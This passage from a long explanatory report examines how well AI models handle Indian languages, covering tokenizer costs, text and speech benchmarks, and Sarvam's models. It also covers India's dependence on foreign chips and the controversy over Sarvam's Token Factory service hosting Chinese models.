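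His claim that voice should be the first interface has mixed support. Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Most-used AI Platform to Find Info in India* reports a LocalCircles survey in which 90 per cent of Indian AI users mainly typed and only 10 per cent mainly spoke. But the survey ended in February 2025, when voice services were worse, and LocalCircles ran it online, so it would have missed most of the people who need voice, such as those who can't read or who own a basic phone.

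### How does a tokenizer split Indian text?

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Most developers build one by a method called byte-pair encoding:

1. The software turns the training text into bytes, the units in which computers store data. An English letter takes one byte, while a character in most Indian scripts takes three.
2. It finds the pair of neighbouring bytes that occurs most often and merges the pair into a single token.
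3. It repeats this, merging tokens into longer ones, until it has a vocabulary of a set size, often between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens.

Common English words become single tokens if the training text is mostly English. If the text contains very little Odia, the software may never merge even the three bytes of one Odia character, leaving each character as three tokens.

Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, found that a tokenizer from the French company Mistral has no tokens for Odia characters. It splits a 37-character Odia sentence into 99 tokens, while Shravan's own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of the same size, uses 21. The Indian developer Sarvam used Mistral's tokenizer for an earlier model, Sarvam-M, so Indian models can have the same problem.

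The usual measure of this splitting is tokenizer fertility, which *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* (2025) defines as the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

### One greeting in three languages

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for a short greeting under the tokenizers of GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o. The word counts and fertility below are calculated from the published sentences.

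| Language | Words | Tokens, GPT-4 | Tokens, GPT-4o | Fertility, GPT-4 | Fertility, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17 | 27 | 24 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Hindi | 17 | 90 | 31 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Tamil | 13 | 116 | 35 | 8.9 | 2.7 |

Developers who use a model through an API usually pay per token. At the same price per token, the Tamil greeting cost 4.3 times as much as the English one under the older tokenizer and costs about 1.5 times as much under the newer one.

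Speed changes in the same way, because a model writes its reply one token at a time. At 50 tokens a second, for example, the English greeting takes about half a second under either tokenizer. The Tamil greeting takes 2.3 seconds under the older tokenizer and 0.7 seconds under the newer one.

A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. On these figures, a window full of Tamil used to hold about 23 per cent as much content as one full of English, and now holds about 69 per cent. A lawyer might therefore have to split up a long Tamil contract that would fit whole in English.

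Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, exaggerates Tamil's disadvantage because Tamil often uses one word where English uses several. Measured by fertility, Tamil now looks almost twice as expensive as English, but the whole greeting needs only 46 per cent more tokens. The total number of tokens for the same meaning is a better measure of cost.

### How much more do Indian languages cost?

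In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) made that comparison for 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into Indian languages. They work for Havon AI, a Mumbai company that has built its own tokenizer, but they published their code and counts. The table shows how many tokens each language needs per English token.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
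| Hindi | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Bengali | 5.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Marathi | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Malayalam | 8.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Tamil | 7.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Punjabi | 7.9 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Odia | 12.5 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Santali | 12.8 | 13.7 | 6.4 |

OpenAI kept the GPT-4o tokenizer for GPT-5, and DeepSeek's V4 models split ordinary text the same way as V3. Arimbur and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers.

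GPT-4o's median across all 25 combinations of language and script is 1.8, but Odia and Santali do much worse. Odia, which more than 35 million people speak, needs almost three times as many tokens as Bengali for the same content.

Arimbur and colleagues also estimated the monthly cost of a customer-service bot that handles 100,000 chats. On GPT-4o, it would cost about Rs 56,600 in English, Rs 89,100 in Hindi and Rs 283,600 in Odia. But on the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the Odia bot would cost about Rs 47,300, less than the English bot on GPT-4o. So a company's choice of model can affect its bill more than its customers' language does. Someone with a free chatbot account pays nothing either way, but may wait longer for an answer.

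Hindi speakers used to avoid most of the extra tokens their language requires by typing it in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi text in Latin letters needed only 40 per cent as many tokens as the same text in Devanagari. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, it needs 8 per cent more than in Devanagari.

A cheaper tokenizer does not guarantee better answers. Arimbur and colleagues tested nine tokenizers on Hindi and Marathi words and found that at most 35 per cent of a tokenizer's splits fell between meaningful parts of a word. Only tests of the models themselves can show how well they understand a language.

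### How well do models read and write?

Results from 2024 are mainly of historical interest. Google's IndicGenBench tested translation, summaries and question answering in 29 Indian languages, and the models did significantly worse in every one than in English. On MILU, a set of exam-style questions in 11 languages, GPT-4o scored highest, averaging 74 per cent.

The gap is smaller in newer tests of widely spoken languages. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tested models in 14 Indian languages, using instructions that a program could check, such as to include a particular keyword or follow a format. Models followed instructions better in English, but they did nearly as well in Hindi. They usually got the format right and had more trouble with exact wording. The gap was smaller for larger models and for models that reason at length before answering.

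Foreign models still struggle with India's less common languages. On *IndicParam* (2025), which tests models on languages with little text online, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 38.6 per cent and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 37.7 per cent. Small models scored about 30 per cent or less. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, also had a lot of room to improve.

If India lost access to ChatGPT or Claude, open-weight models could stand in for them, but *IndicIFEval* found that proprietary models were clearly better across Indian languages as a whole. A bank that switched to an open-weight model might notice little change in Hindi but a serious decline in a smaller language. Among the open-weight models tested, Google's Gemma models held up best across languages, so they would be a sensible place to start.

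Foreign models are hard to rank against Indian ones because developers choose different tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that no test of Indian languages had become a common standard. AI4Bharat's *Indic LLM-Arena* avoids this problem by having users enter a prompt in any mix of languages, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Votes are a good measure of whether an answer sounds natural, but voters may not notice when a fluent answer is wrong.

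### Do models know Indian life and law?

A model can write perfect Marathi without knowing much about Maharashtra. Someone in Pune who asks about a land record probably needs a document called the 7/12 extract, while a landowner in neighboring Karnataka needs one called the RTC. A model that confused the two could give grammatically faultless advice that sent the person looking for the wrong document.

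OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of this kind of knowledge. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, including journalists, scholars and artists, who wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages. The questions cover ten subjects, among them food, religion, literature, and law and ethics. The experts wrote them directly in each language, while most such tests use translated questions. For each question, an expert listed what a good answer should include or avoid and how many points each item was worth. Another AI model marks the answers against that list.

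OpenAI found that its models had improved significantly over two years on IndQA, its benchmark for Indian languages, but still had substantial room to improve. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed, which makes every score look low and may put its models at a disadvantage against Google's. The questions also differ between languages, so a higher score in Hindi than in Odia would not prove that a model knows Hindi better.

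MILU found a similar divide in 2024, with models doing worse on law, governance, arts and humanities than on science and engineering. Science is much the same everywhere, so a model can learn it from English text and answer in Hindi. But it can learn about a local festival or a state's tenancy law only if its training data covers them.

The Indian IT ministry's *Inspect India Evals* (2026) also found uneven safety results when it tested five open-weight models. All five refused every harmful request in one set of Indian-language prompts, but their scores ranged from 20 to 100 per cent on safety around India's digital public infrastructure, which includes Aadhaar and UPI. A model can evidently refuse an obviously dangerous request in an Indian language and still mishandle one that requires knowledge of an Indian system.

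The ministry tested only models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how well ChatGPT or Gemini perform. Google's Gemma 2 tied for first place with Sarvam-M on the overall index, at 80 per cent. In August, AI4Bharat and its partner Josh Talks, an Indian media company, announced a wider platform that will also test Indian legal reasoning and cultural appropriateness, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026).

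### How well do models understand Indian speech?

The best evidence on speech comes from an earlier project by the same two organisations. For *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) collected 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations from 36,691 people in 15 languages. They chose recordings from each region in proportion to its population and kept most of the test data private so that developers could not train on it.

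The researchers scored each system by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if a system adds many words. The researchers accepted several versions of each word so that harmless spelling differences would not count as errors, including 48 combinations for the name of the actor Amitabh Bachchan. Gemini transcribed his name correctly, while OpenAI's Whisper produced "I m not a cent" and xAI's Grok produced "I am David Chen".

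The table shows error rates from Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (August 2026). Lower is better, and a dash means the language has no score.

| Language | Google Gemini 3 Pro | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Amazon Transcribe | Microsoft Speech-to-Text | OpenAI GPT Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.7% | 5.9% | 4.8% | 7.5% | 10.3% |
| Bengali | 6.7% | 7.9% | 6.5% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
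| Marathi | 8.8% | 10.3% | 7.7% | 29.3% | 20.5% |
| Tamil | 11.7% | 15.3% | 12.3% | 22.8% | 23.6% |
| Malayalam | 16.3% | 16.4% | 20.6% | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| Telugu | 18.4% | 19.6% | 13.9% | – | 30.0% |
| Urdu | 6.9% | 19.2% | – | 23.3% | 39.7% |
| Bhojpuri | 15.3% | 17.6% | 27.5% | 31.6% | 31.2% |
| Odia | 17.9% | 17.7% | 13.8% | – | – |
| Maithili | 20.3% | – | – | – | – |

Bhogale and colleagues treat 20 per cent as a rough limit for practical use. All five systems are well within it in Hindi. Gemini exceeds it only in Maithili, and only slightly, while OpenAI's system exceeds it in most of the languages it covers. An average across languages would not show either result.

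Sarvam's speech system made fewer errors than Gemini in most languages. Raghavan was once AI4Bharat's chief mentor, so the test is not fully independent of Sarvam. That should not affect the comparison among foreign systems.

Error rates also vary with where people live. In April, Bhogale and colleagues averaged four systems' error rates by district and found that they ranged from about 4 per cent in Nainital, in the Hindi-speaking north, to 44 per cent in Mannarakkat, in Kerala. Systems did especially badly with people who had moved, getting between 55 and 65 per cent of words wrong for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu. A government helpline that used such systems could therefore serve migrant workers worse than most other callers.

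Tests with clean recordings miss much of this. GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 18.6 per cent on Tamil sentences read aloud for a public test called FLEURS, but 64.2 per cent on the Tamil phone conversations. Noise, interruptions and switches into English probably explain part of the difference, though developers may also have tuned their systems to the public test.

Some mistakes matter more than the error rate suggests. Microsoft's system leaves out about 6 per cent of words such as "not", compared with about 1 per cent for Gemini. In one Urdu clip, it reversed the meaning of a remark about making sure a call was not disturbed. It also sometimes hears the Urdu word for "better" as the number 72, which sounds similar. A bank could not safely let such a system act on a customer's spoken instructions without checking them first.

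Urdu sounds much like Hindi but is normally written in a Perso-Arabic script. ElevenLabs' system sometimes transcribes it in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) traces about half of the system's Urdu errors to passages in the wrong script. Many of the words in those passages are otherwise correct, so software could fix them by converting the script.

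### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap with English has narrowed quickly in the larger languages. In Nepali, one of India's scheduled languages, *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) measured 11.0 tokens per word for GPT-2, 7.0 for GPT-4 and 2.3 for GPT-4o. English stayed between 1.2 and 1.3.

OpenAI's speech systems have also improved, though they score poorly against Google's. In the August results, the older GPT-4o Mini Transcribe had error rates of 18 per cent in Hindi, 49 per cent in Tamil and 159 per cent in Malayalam. OpenAI's newer real-time system cut those to about 10, 24 and 38 per cent. The older system's Malayalam transcripts were mostly nonsense, and the newer system still gets too much Malayalam wrong for many uses.

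Raghavan was right to concede that foreign models have improved. Their progress weakens the argument for a national model if that argument rests only on Hindi. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so foreign companies have a strong commercial reason to keep improving how their models handle it.

Foreign developers have less reason to work on Santali, which about seven million people in India speak. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs more tokens for Santali than GPT-4's did, though it needs fewer for every other Indian language in the comparison. The comparison omits three scheduled languages, Bodo, Dogri and Konkani, because the standard set of translated sentences does not include them. Sarvam's current tokenizer needs only 1.8 times as many tokens for Santali as for English, so a developer that makes the effort can remove most of the disadvantage.

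## What has Sarvam built, and how independent is it?

Sarvam has trained two large language models from scratch and published both for anyone to download. It also sells speech and document tools and, since November, access to other companies' models. Its larger language model is competitive with small, cheap foreign models but well behind the best ones, especially in programming and factual knowledge. India could keep running Sarvam's models if every foreign supplier left, but Sarvam could not train new ones without Nvidia's chips.

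### The French model Sarvam started from

Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, was adapted from a French model. Sarvam further trained Mistral Small, an open-weight model with about 24 billion parameters, according to Nvidia's *sarvamai / sarvam-m*. This is a cheap way to get a usable model, but Mistral had already chosen most of the training text and the tokenizer, so Sarvam-M had no tokens for Odia characters.

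The government had already picked Sarvam to build a national model, so some people expected more. *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate* (Agarwal, 2025) described the criticism Sarvam faced only weeks after it became the public face of India's sovereign AI programme. Sarvam has since withdrawn Sarvam-M from its paid service.

### How do the 2026 models work?

Sarvam announced its 30-billion and 105-billion-parameter models at the February summit and published the parameters soon after. The table draws on Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, the company's model cards, and *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), an evaluation by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis.

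| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion |
| Active parameters | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion |
| Pre-training text | 16 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens |
| Context window | 65,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Input and output | Text only | Text only |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Sarvam product that uses it | Samvaad, for voice and chat agents | Indus, the chat app |

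Both models use a design called **mixture of experts**, in which most layers contain 128 small sub-networks, the experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and passes the token to only a few of them. In the larger model, the router picks eight experts, and one more handles every token, according to Vultr's *Sarvam 105B*. The model therefore uses about a tenth of its parameters on a given token. Running it takes roughly as much computation as running a model with 10 billion parameters, although the computer still has to hold all 106 billion in memory.

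The larger model also saves memory on long documents. A language model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read so that it can refer back to earlier text. For a long contract, these can take up more memory than an operator can spare. The 105B model uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values into a smaller set of numbers and reconstructs them as needed.

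Sarvam trained both models in three stages:

1. **Pre-training.** The text came from the web, code, mathematics, reference material and Indian-language writing. Sarvam also generated a lot of synthetic text for every category.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learned from examples of good answers. Sarvam took many of the questions from open datasets, which it found were mostly too easy and too alike, and wrote harder ones to fill the gaps. It added examples of risks specific to India.
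3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model tried each problem several times, and a program scored the attempts, for example by running the code or checking the sum. Training then made the better attempts more likely. Sarvam removed problems that the model always or never solved, because neither kind teaches it anything, and spent most of its computing on those at the edge of its ability.

The company's tokenizer covers all 22 scheduled languages in 12 scripts, but its training text concentrates on the ten most widely spoken. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists only those ten and English as supported. The model accepts each of the ten in its own script, in Latin letters or mixed with English. It can therefore process Santali efficiently but may not answer well in it. The card for the smaller model, Hugging Face's *sarvam-30b-gguf*, goes further and claims leading performance for its size across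 22 languages.

The Apache licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models. Sarvam can't withdraw it from people who already have a copy, so a state government could keep using the 105B model even if the company failed or an American firm bought it.

### How much computing did they take?

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

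For each token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. For Sarvam's models, this gives:

105B: 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³

30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²³

The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, synthetic text and failed experiments, which together could add a lot.

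The largest of Alibaba's first Qwen3 models, which came out almost a year earlier, has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than six times as many as Sarvam's 105B model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, about 13 times as many as the 105B model took.

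According to Business Today's *The Sarvam moment* (2026), the Indian data-centre company Yotta provided Sarvam with 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for the work under the IndiaAI Mission. An H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. If the chips averaged 30 per cent of that, which is common, the final run for the 105B model would have taken about a week.

Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes early clusters that were unreliable during month-long runs, and chips that sat underused while slower processors cleaned up noisy text. Sarvam's engineers learned to deal with these problems, and that experience may be worth more to India than the models, which will be out of date within a year or two.

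### How good are the language models?

Sarvam's own results and an outside firm's give different impressions. The table compares the version of the 105B model that Sarvam released early in the year with three open-weight models of similar size: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Published by | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next |
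|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Sarvam | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Sarvam | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short programming problems) | Sarvam | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Tau2 (customer-service tasks) | Sarvam | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Sarvam | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
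| Intelligence Index (a mix of tests) | Artificial Analysis | 18 | 23 | 33 | – |
| TerminalBench Hard (work at a command line) | Artificial Analysis | 1.5 | 20.5 | – | – |

By Sarvam's figures, the 105B model matches its rivals in maths and science and beats them in customer service. On Artificial Analysis' overall index, it trails all four open-weight models of similar size in the comparison, including the two in the table. The smaller model did worse, scoring 12 against 30 for GLM-4.7-Flash, another Chinese model of about its size. Sarvam-M had scored 8, which the 105B model more than doubled in under a year.

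Sarvam's chosen tests and those run by Artificial Analysis both show that Sarvam's model is relatively good at tasks with several steps, such as handling a customer's request, and poor at serious software work. Artificial Analysis also tests whether a model says it doesn't know a fact instead of guessing, which Sarvam's chosen tests don't measure. The 105B model usually guessed, and it scored −60 on a scale that subtracts points for wrong answers. This is a problem in a chatbot for people who may have no other way to check an answer.

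Some of Sarvam's reported scores also conflict. Its text gives the 30B model 88.3 on AIME, but its table gives 80.0. The larger model scored 88.3, so someone probably copied the wrong number. *sarvam-105b*, a repost of the 105B model card by the Hugging Face user justkapoor, lists Qwen3-Next at 60.9 on SWE-bench, while Sarvam's announcement lists it at 34.5. If the higher figure is right, Sarvam's model came last on that test instead of third.

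Sarvam built its own test for Indian languages. It wrote 110 prompts in English on general chat, science, maths and programming, and translated each into 22 languages in both native script and Latin letters. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. On average, Sarvam's 105B model won 90 per cent of the comparisons and its 30B model won 89 per cent.

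These results suggest that the models write Indian languages well, but the 90 per cent figure probably overstates how good they are. Sarvam chose the prompts and the rival models, and an AI model judged the answers. A model could also win on script or brevity without knowing more. Translated questions test little knowledge of Indian law or customs. A blind vote by Indian users, like the one AI4Bharat runs, would be better evidence.

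### How far behind the frontier is Sarvam?

Sarvam compared the 105B model with some larger models from the first half of 2025. The 105B model beat Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in maths, science and web research, but it scored 45.0 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, against 66.6 for Claude and 68.1 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Sarvam's best model was therefore well behind products that were already about a year old in the use that matters most to India's IT firms.

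On 22 November 2026 the company released new parameters for the model under the name Sarvam-105B-1711. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Sarvam placed it in the "Flash-Lite" class, named after the small, cheap version of Google's Gemini. An X user called Pratham averaged eight tests of conversational agents and got 73.9 for Sarvam, 74.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 66.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. According to the model card, the results come from internal testing.

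These tests cover what Sarvam's customers mostly buy, and matching Google on them is an achievement for a core group of about 15 people. But Google and OpenAI also sell much stronger models, which Sarvam did not claim to match.

Sarvam's model is also cheaper. Until the end of 2026, it costs Rs 10 per million input tokens and Rs 25 per million output tokens. Pratham put that at about $0.15 per million tokens, against $0.85 for Flash-Lite. Rs 25 is closer to $0.27, so Pratham's figure for Sarvam probably blends input and output prices. Sarvam's prices are also introductory, and a company with investors' money can sell below cost for a while, as the American companies have done in India.

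### Speech and documents

Sarvam's best result in an outside test is in speech recognition, where it beat Gemini in most of the *Voice of India* languages.

The company launched several speech and document products in one week before the February summit. AI Tech Connect's *What Sarvam shipped in seven days* lists speech recognition in 22 languages, a text-to-speech system called Bulbul V3 with more than 35 voices in 11 languages, and Sarvam Vision, which turns pictures of documents into text. Vision scored 84.3 per cent on olmOCR-Bench, a public test of document reading.

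Some coverage overstated these results. *India’s Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, from the national accountants' institute (ICAI), presented Vision and Bulbul as having outperformed Gemini and ChatGPT. Both are specialised tools. They may well be better than a general chatbot at reading a scanned page or speaking Tamil aloud, but that would not make Sarvam's technology better overall. The olmOCR test also consists mainly of English documents, so it is weak evidence of how well Vision would read old land records in Marathi.

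A narrow lead can still be valuable. A clerk who has to enter a million paper forms needs a tool that reads them accurately, but doesn't need it to write software.

### Who uses Sarvam's models?

Sarvam's main customers are companies and public bodies. UIDAI, the agency that runs Aadhaar, uses Sarvam's AI to collect spoken feedback and warn people about fraud in their own languages. The lender Tata Capital and the software company Infosys use Sarvam's AI agents for identity checks, sales and customer support by phone and WhatsApp.

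The government's Press Information Bureau says Sarvam's conversational agents have handled more than 100 million interactions. Nvidia's claim that Sarvam "now reaches 1.4 billion Indians" refers to India's population, which the Aadhaar service could in principle reach, rather than to a count of users.

Others can also build on the open models. Bhashini, the government's translation platform, has added them to a collection of more than 350 models that it runs on an Indian cloud, according to *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models*. A ministry that uses them there does not have to send its data to Sarvam or, under the licence, pay Sarvam for them.

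### What is the trillion-parameter model for?

Sarvam's next large model will have more than a trillion parameters. Chief executive Pratyush Kumar announced at a launch event in Bengaluru that it would be built from scratch to compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and science, according to AskFuzz's *IIT Bombay alumnus joins Sarvam as AI adviser*. In November, Business Standard also listed work on biological molecules and 3D printing, and said small models could not do these tasks.

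The list marks a change of direction from Indian languages, a gap that foreign companies have been slow to fill, to programming and cybersecurity, where they are strongest. But those are also the fields where losing access to foreign models would hurt India most. During the Fable 5 suspension, India's cybersecurity agency had to use weaker models, and a good Indian one would have been useful even if it was not the best in the world.

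The training run itself looks affordable if the model has 30 billion active parameters and Sarvam trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Both numbers are guesses based on other models of this size.

6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about five times as much computing as the 105B model took, or roughly five weeks on the same 4,096 chips at 30 per cent of their peak. Reinforcement learning for programming could add much more, because the model has to attempt long tasks many times. Sarvam will also need good training problems and people who know how to design them. Its SWE-bench score suggests that the company is further behind in this area than in computing power.

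### How independent is Sarvam?

The answer depends on the layer, and on whether the question is about running today's models or building tomorrow's.

| Layer | What comes from abroad | Could a foreign supplier take it away? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished models | Nothing essential | No | High |
| Training data | Much of the web text; open datasets, including Nvidia's | Not the copies Sarvam has | Fairly high |
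| Research | Most of the basic methods | Not once published; newer work could stay secret | Moderate |
| Investors | American venture funds and Nvidia | They could decline to invest again | Moderate |
| Software | Nvidia's tools for training and running models | Updates and hosted services, yes | Low |
| Chips | All of them | New ones, yes | Very low |

**Chips and software.** Sarvam depends on Nvidia for networking equipment and software as well as chips. It used Nvidia's networking equipment to connect the 4,096 chips and Nvidia's Megatron-LM and NeMo software to divide the training among them. Nvidia engineers also helped Sarvam find the slow steps in the 30B model and rewrote them for Nvidia's hardware. This made the model faster and cheaper, but Sarvam would have to repeat much of that work to move to another company's chips.

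Running the models is easier than training them. A compressed version of the November model takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on a single Nvidia workstation card. Sarvam has also adapted the 30B model to run on an Apple laptop. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to India, thousands of offices and universities could keep using Sarvam's models on machines they already owned.

Sarvam trained its models from scratch, but it didn't invent most of the methods it used. Aigazine's *Sarvam AI releases 2 reasoning models* notes that multi-head latent attention came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Sarvam adapted, also came from DeepSeek. Sarvam changed how GRPO weighs each attempt, borrowing from CISPO, a technique published by another Chinese company, MiniMax.

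Every AI developer borrows in this way, and nobody can take back a published idea. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing their research, as the leading American ones largely have, Sarvam would have to discover more for itself or fall further behind.

**Data.** Much of the text on the web is foreign, and Nvidia lists its own Nemotron datasets among those Sarvam used. The supply chain for Indian speech data is mostly domestic. Shaastra, an IIT Madras magazine, reports that the companies Karya and Megdap work with charities, self-help groups and district officials to recruit people who record themselves speaking local dialects. Transcribers then write down the recordings for developers such as Sarvam and AI4Bharat. This data is probably Sarvam's most durable advantage, because a foreign rival would need similar local contacts to collect it.

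Sarvam was worth $1.5 billion in April. Its early backers included Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, both American, and Peak XV, formerly the Indian arm of the American fund Sequoia. The Indian software company HCLTech led this year's Series B round, and Nvidia also invested.

Foreign shareholders can't switch off a model, and the money they have paid is already in India. Their influence is more gradual, since they want a return and may prefer a profitable service to a national project that loses money. Nvidia also gains whenever Sarvam buys more chips, so it shares Raghavan's interest in building large models in India but not in reducing the country's reliance on American hardware.

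### The Token Factory dispute

Raghavan's company, Sarvam, launched Token Factory on 17 November 2026, the same day he told the Bengaluru Tech Summit that India should stop renting foreign AI. The service gives developers paid access, through a single API, to Sarvam's models and to open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The models run on GPUs in India.

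Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), a Bloomberg report, traced the harsh online reaction to Sarvam's history as a leading advocate of Indian AI and one of the first start-ups to receive subsidised computing. Critics complained that Sarvam had used public support to build a business on foreign models, and that it had abandoned its purpose.

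#### Did Sarvam misuse public support?

The founders replied that Sarvam had trained the 105B model on GPUs subsidised by the IndiaAI Mission, but ran Token Factory on other chips. "Those chips are entirely funded by private money," Raghavan said. Kumar added on X that about 20 start-ups had received the same discount, and that the government had paid the subsidy to cloud providers, not to Sarvam.

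On 25 November, S. Krishnan of the IT ministry told reporters that the ministry saw no misuse of IndiaAI Mission support by Sarvam (ANI report in Webindia123, *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row*, 2026). He said the support was for building Indian models, which the company had delivered, and that the ministry would continue to support Sarvam's trillion-parameter model.

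Sarvam probably kept to the terms of its support, but Krishnan said his view rested partly on "what Sarvam has told us", so it was not the result of an audit. The subsidy could also still have helped Sarvam's work on separate chips. When the government pays part of the cost of training, a company has more of its own money for other projects, and Sarvam's engineers learned to run large models efficiently while building the subsidised ones. A government that subsidises start-ups should expect such benefits and may even want them.

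In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accepted that a company with public support should answer for what it promised to build. But they put more of the blame on the government, which they said had picked a few champions without creating the wider industry they need.

#### Has Sarvam changed its mission?

Kumar denied it. "We haven't changed our motto," he told Bloomberg. He said building models takes a lot of capital and selling tokens helps pay for it. Krishnan agreed that AI companies need a source of revenue and said other start-ups had approached the ministry with similar plans.

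Sarvam's services are clearly in demand. The company said it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day with one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* lists a price of Rs 14 per million tokens of new input and Rs 55 for output. If customers paid the new-input price for every token, Sarvam would take in about Rs 230 crore a year, five times its revenue in the last financial year. The true figure could be much lower, because Sarvam charges only Rs 0.25 per million tokens for input it has recently processed, and software agents repeatedly send the same text.

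Unlike Sarvam's model, DeepSeek's accepts images. It can also take in about a million tokens at once, eight times as many as the 105B model. Its output costs more than twice as much, so customers who choose it presumably need those abilities or find its answers better. Sarvam's documentation for an earlier version, *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, recommended a Sarvam model for Indian languages.

The business case is therefore sound, but it could put Sarvam's mission at risk. If most of the revenue comes from DeepSeek's model, investors may ask why Sarvam should spend so much on building its own. The columnist Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, was optimistic about India's position where most people were pessimistic. Whether he is right will depend largely on how much of the money Sarvam puts into the trillion-parameter model.

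#### Is running a foreign model in India a form of control?

Raghavan argued that a model on foreign servers, open or proprietary, always carries a risk that data will leak, and that Token Factory keeps Indians' data in India. Otherwise, he said, Indians would pay for tokens and then "double-pay with their own data". Krishnan gave the same reason for the government's use of open-weight models. Kumar said many Indian companies also needed faster responses than servers abroad could give.

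The point about data is right for someone who would otherwise use DeepSeek's own service, which stores data in China. It is weaker against the American companies, which don't train on paying business customers' data by default. Indians who pay for a personal ChatGPT plan may well be giving up their data as well as their money, but Token Factory is for developers and companies.

Local hosting gives India more control over access than over data. Neither Beijing nor DeepSeek can switch off a copy that runs in an Indian data centre, and an American order like the one against Fable 5 would not reach it directly. A customer who has a dispute with Sarvam can download the same model and run it elsewhere. In June Kumar had told Indians not to confuse access with ownership. Token Factory sells access, but its customers could also have their own copies of the models, so they are in a better position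 than Anthropic's customers were.

The control is limited, because DeepSeek still decides what goes into the next version and whether to publish it. Its models may also reflect Chinese censorship wherever they run, for example in answers about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. An Indian company can retrain an open model to correct the faults it finds, but it can't inspect the training data to look for others.

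Only half of Raghavan's warning applies to Token Factory, too. A bank that uses DeepSeek through Sarvam still imports the intelligence, but it exports no data, so it avoids the exchange he compared with cotton and cloth. In February he said India must understand AI from the foundational level, and by that standard the bank remains dependent on another country. If independence is a matter of degree, though, the bank has moved a long way towards it without waiting for India to build a model as good as DeepSeek's.

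## What is the Indian government doing to build AI at home?

The Indian government mainly pays for computing time so that Indian companies can train their own AI models on chips in India. It does this through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a five-year budget of about $1.1 billion but had spent less than 3 per cent of it by the end of 2025. The budget could pay for many models like Sarvam's, but it is far too small to match the spending of the leading American companies.

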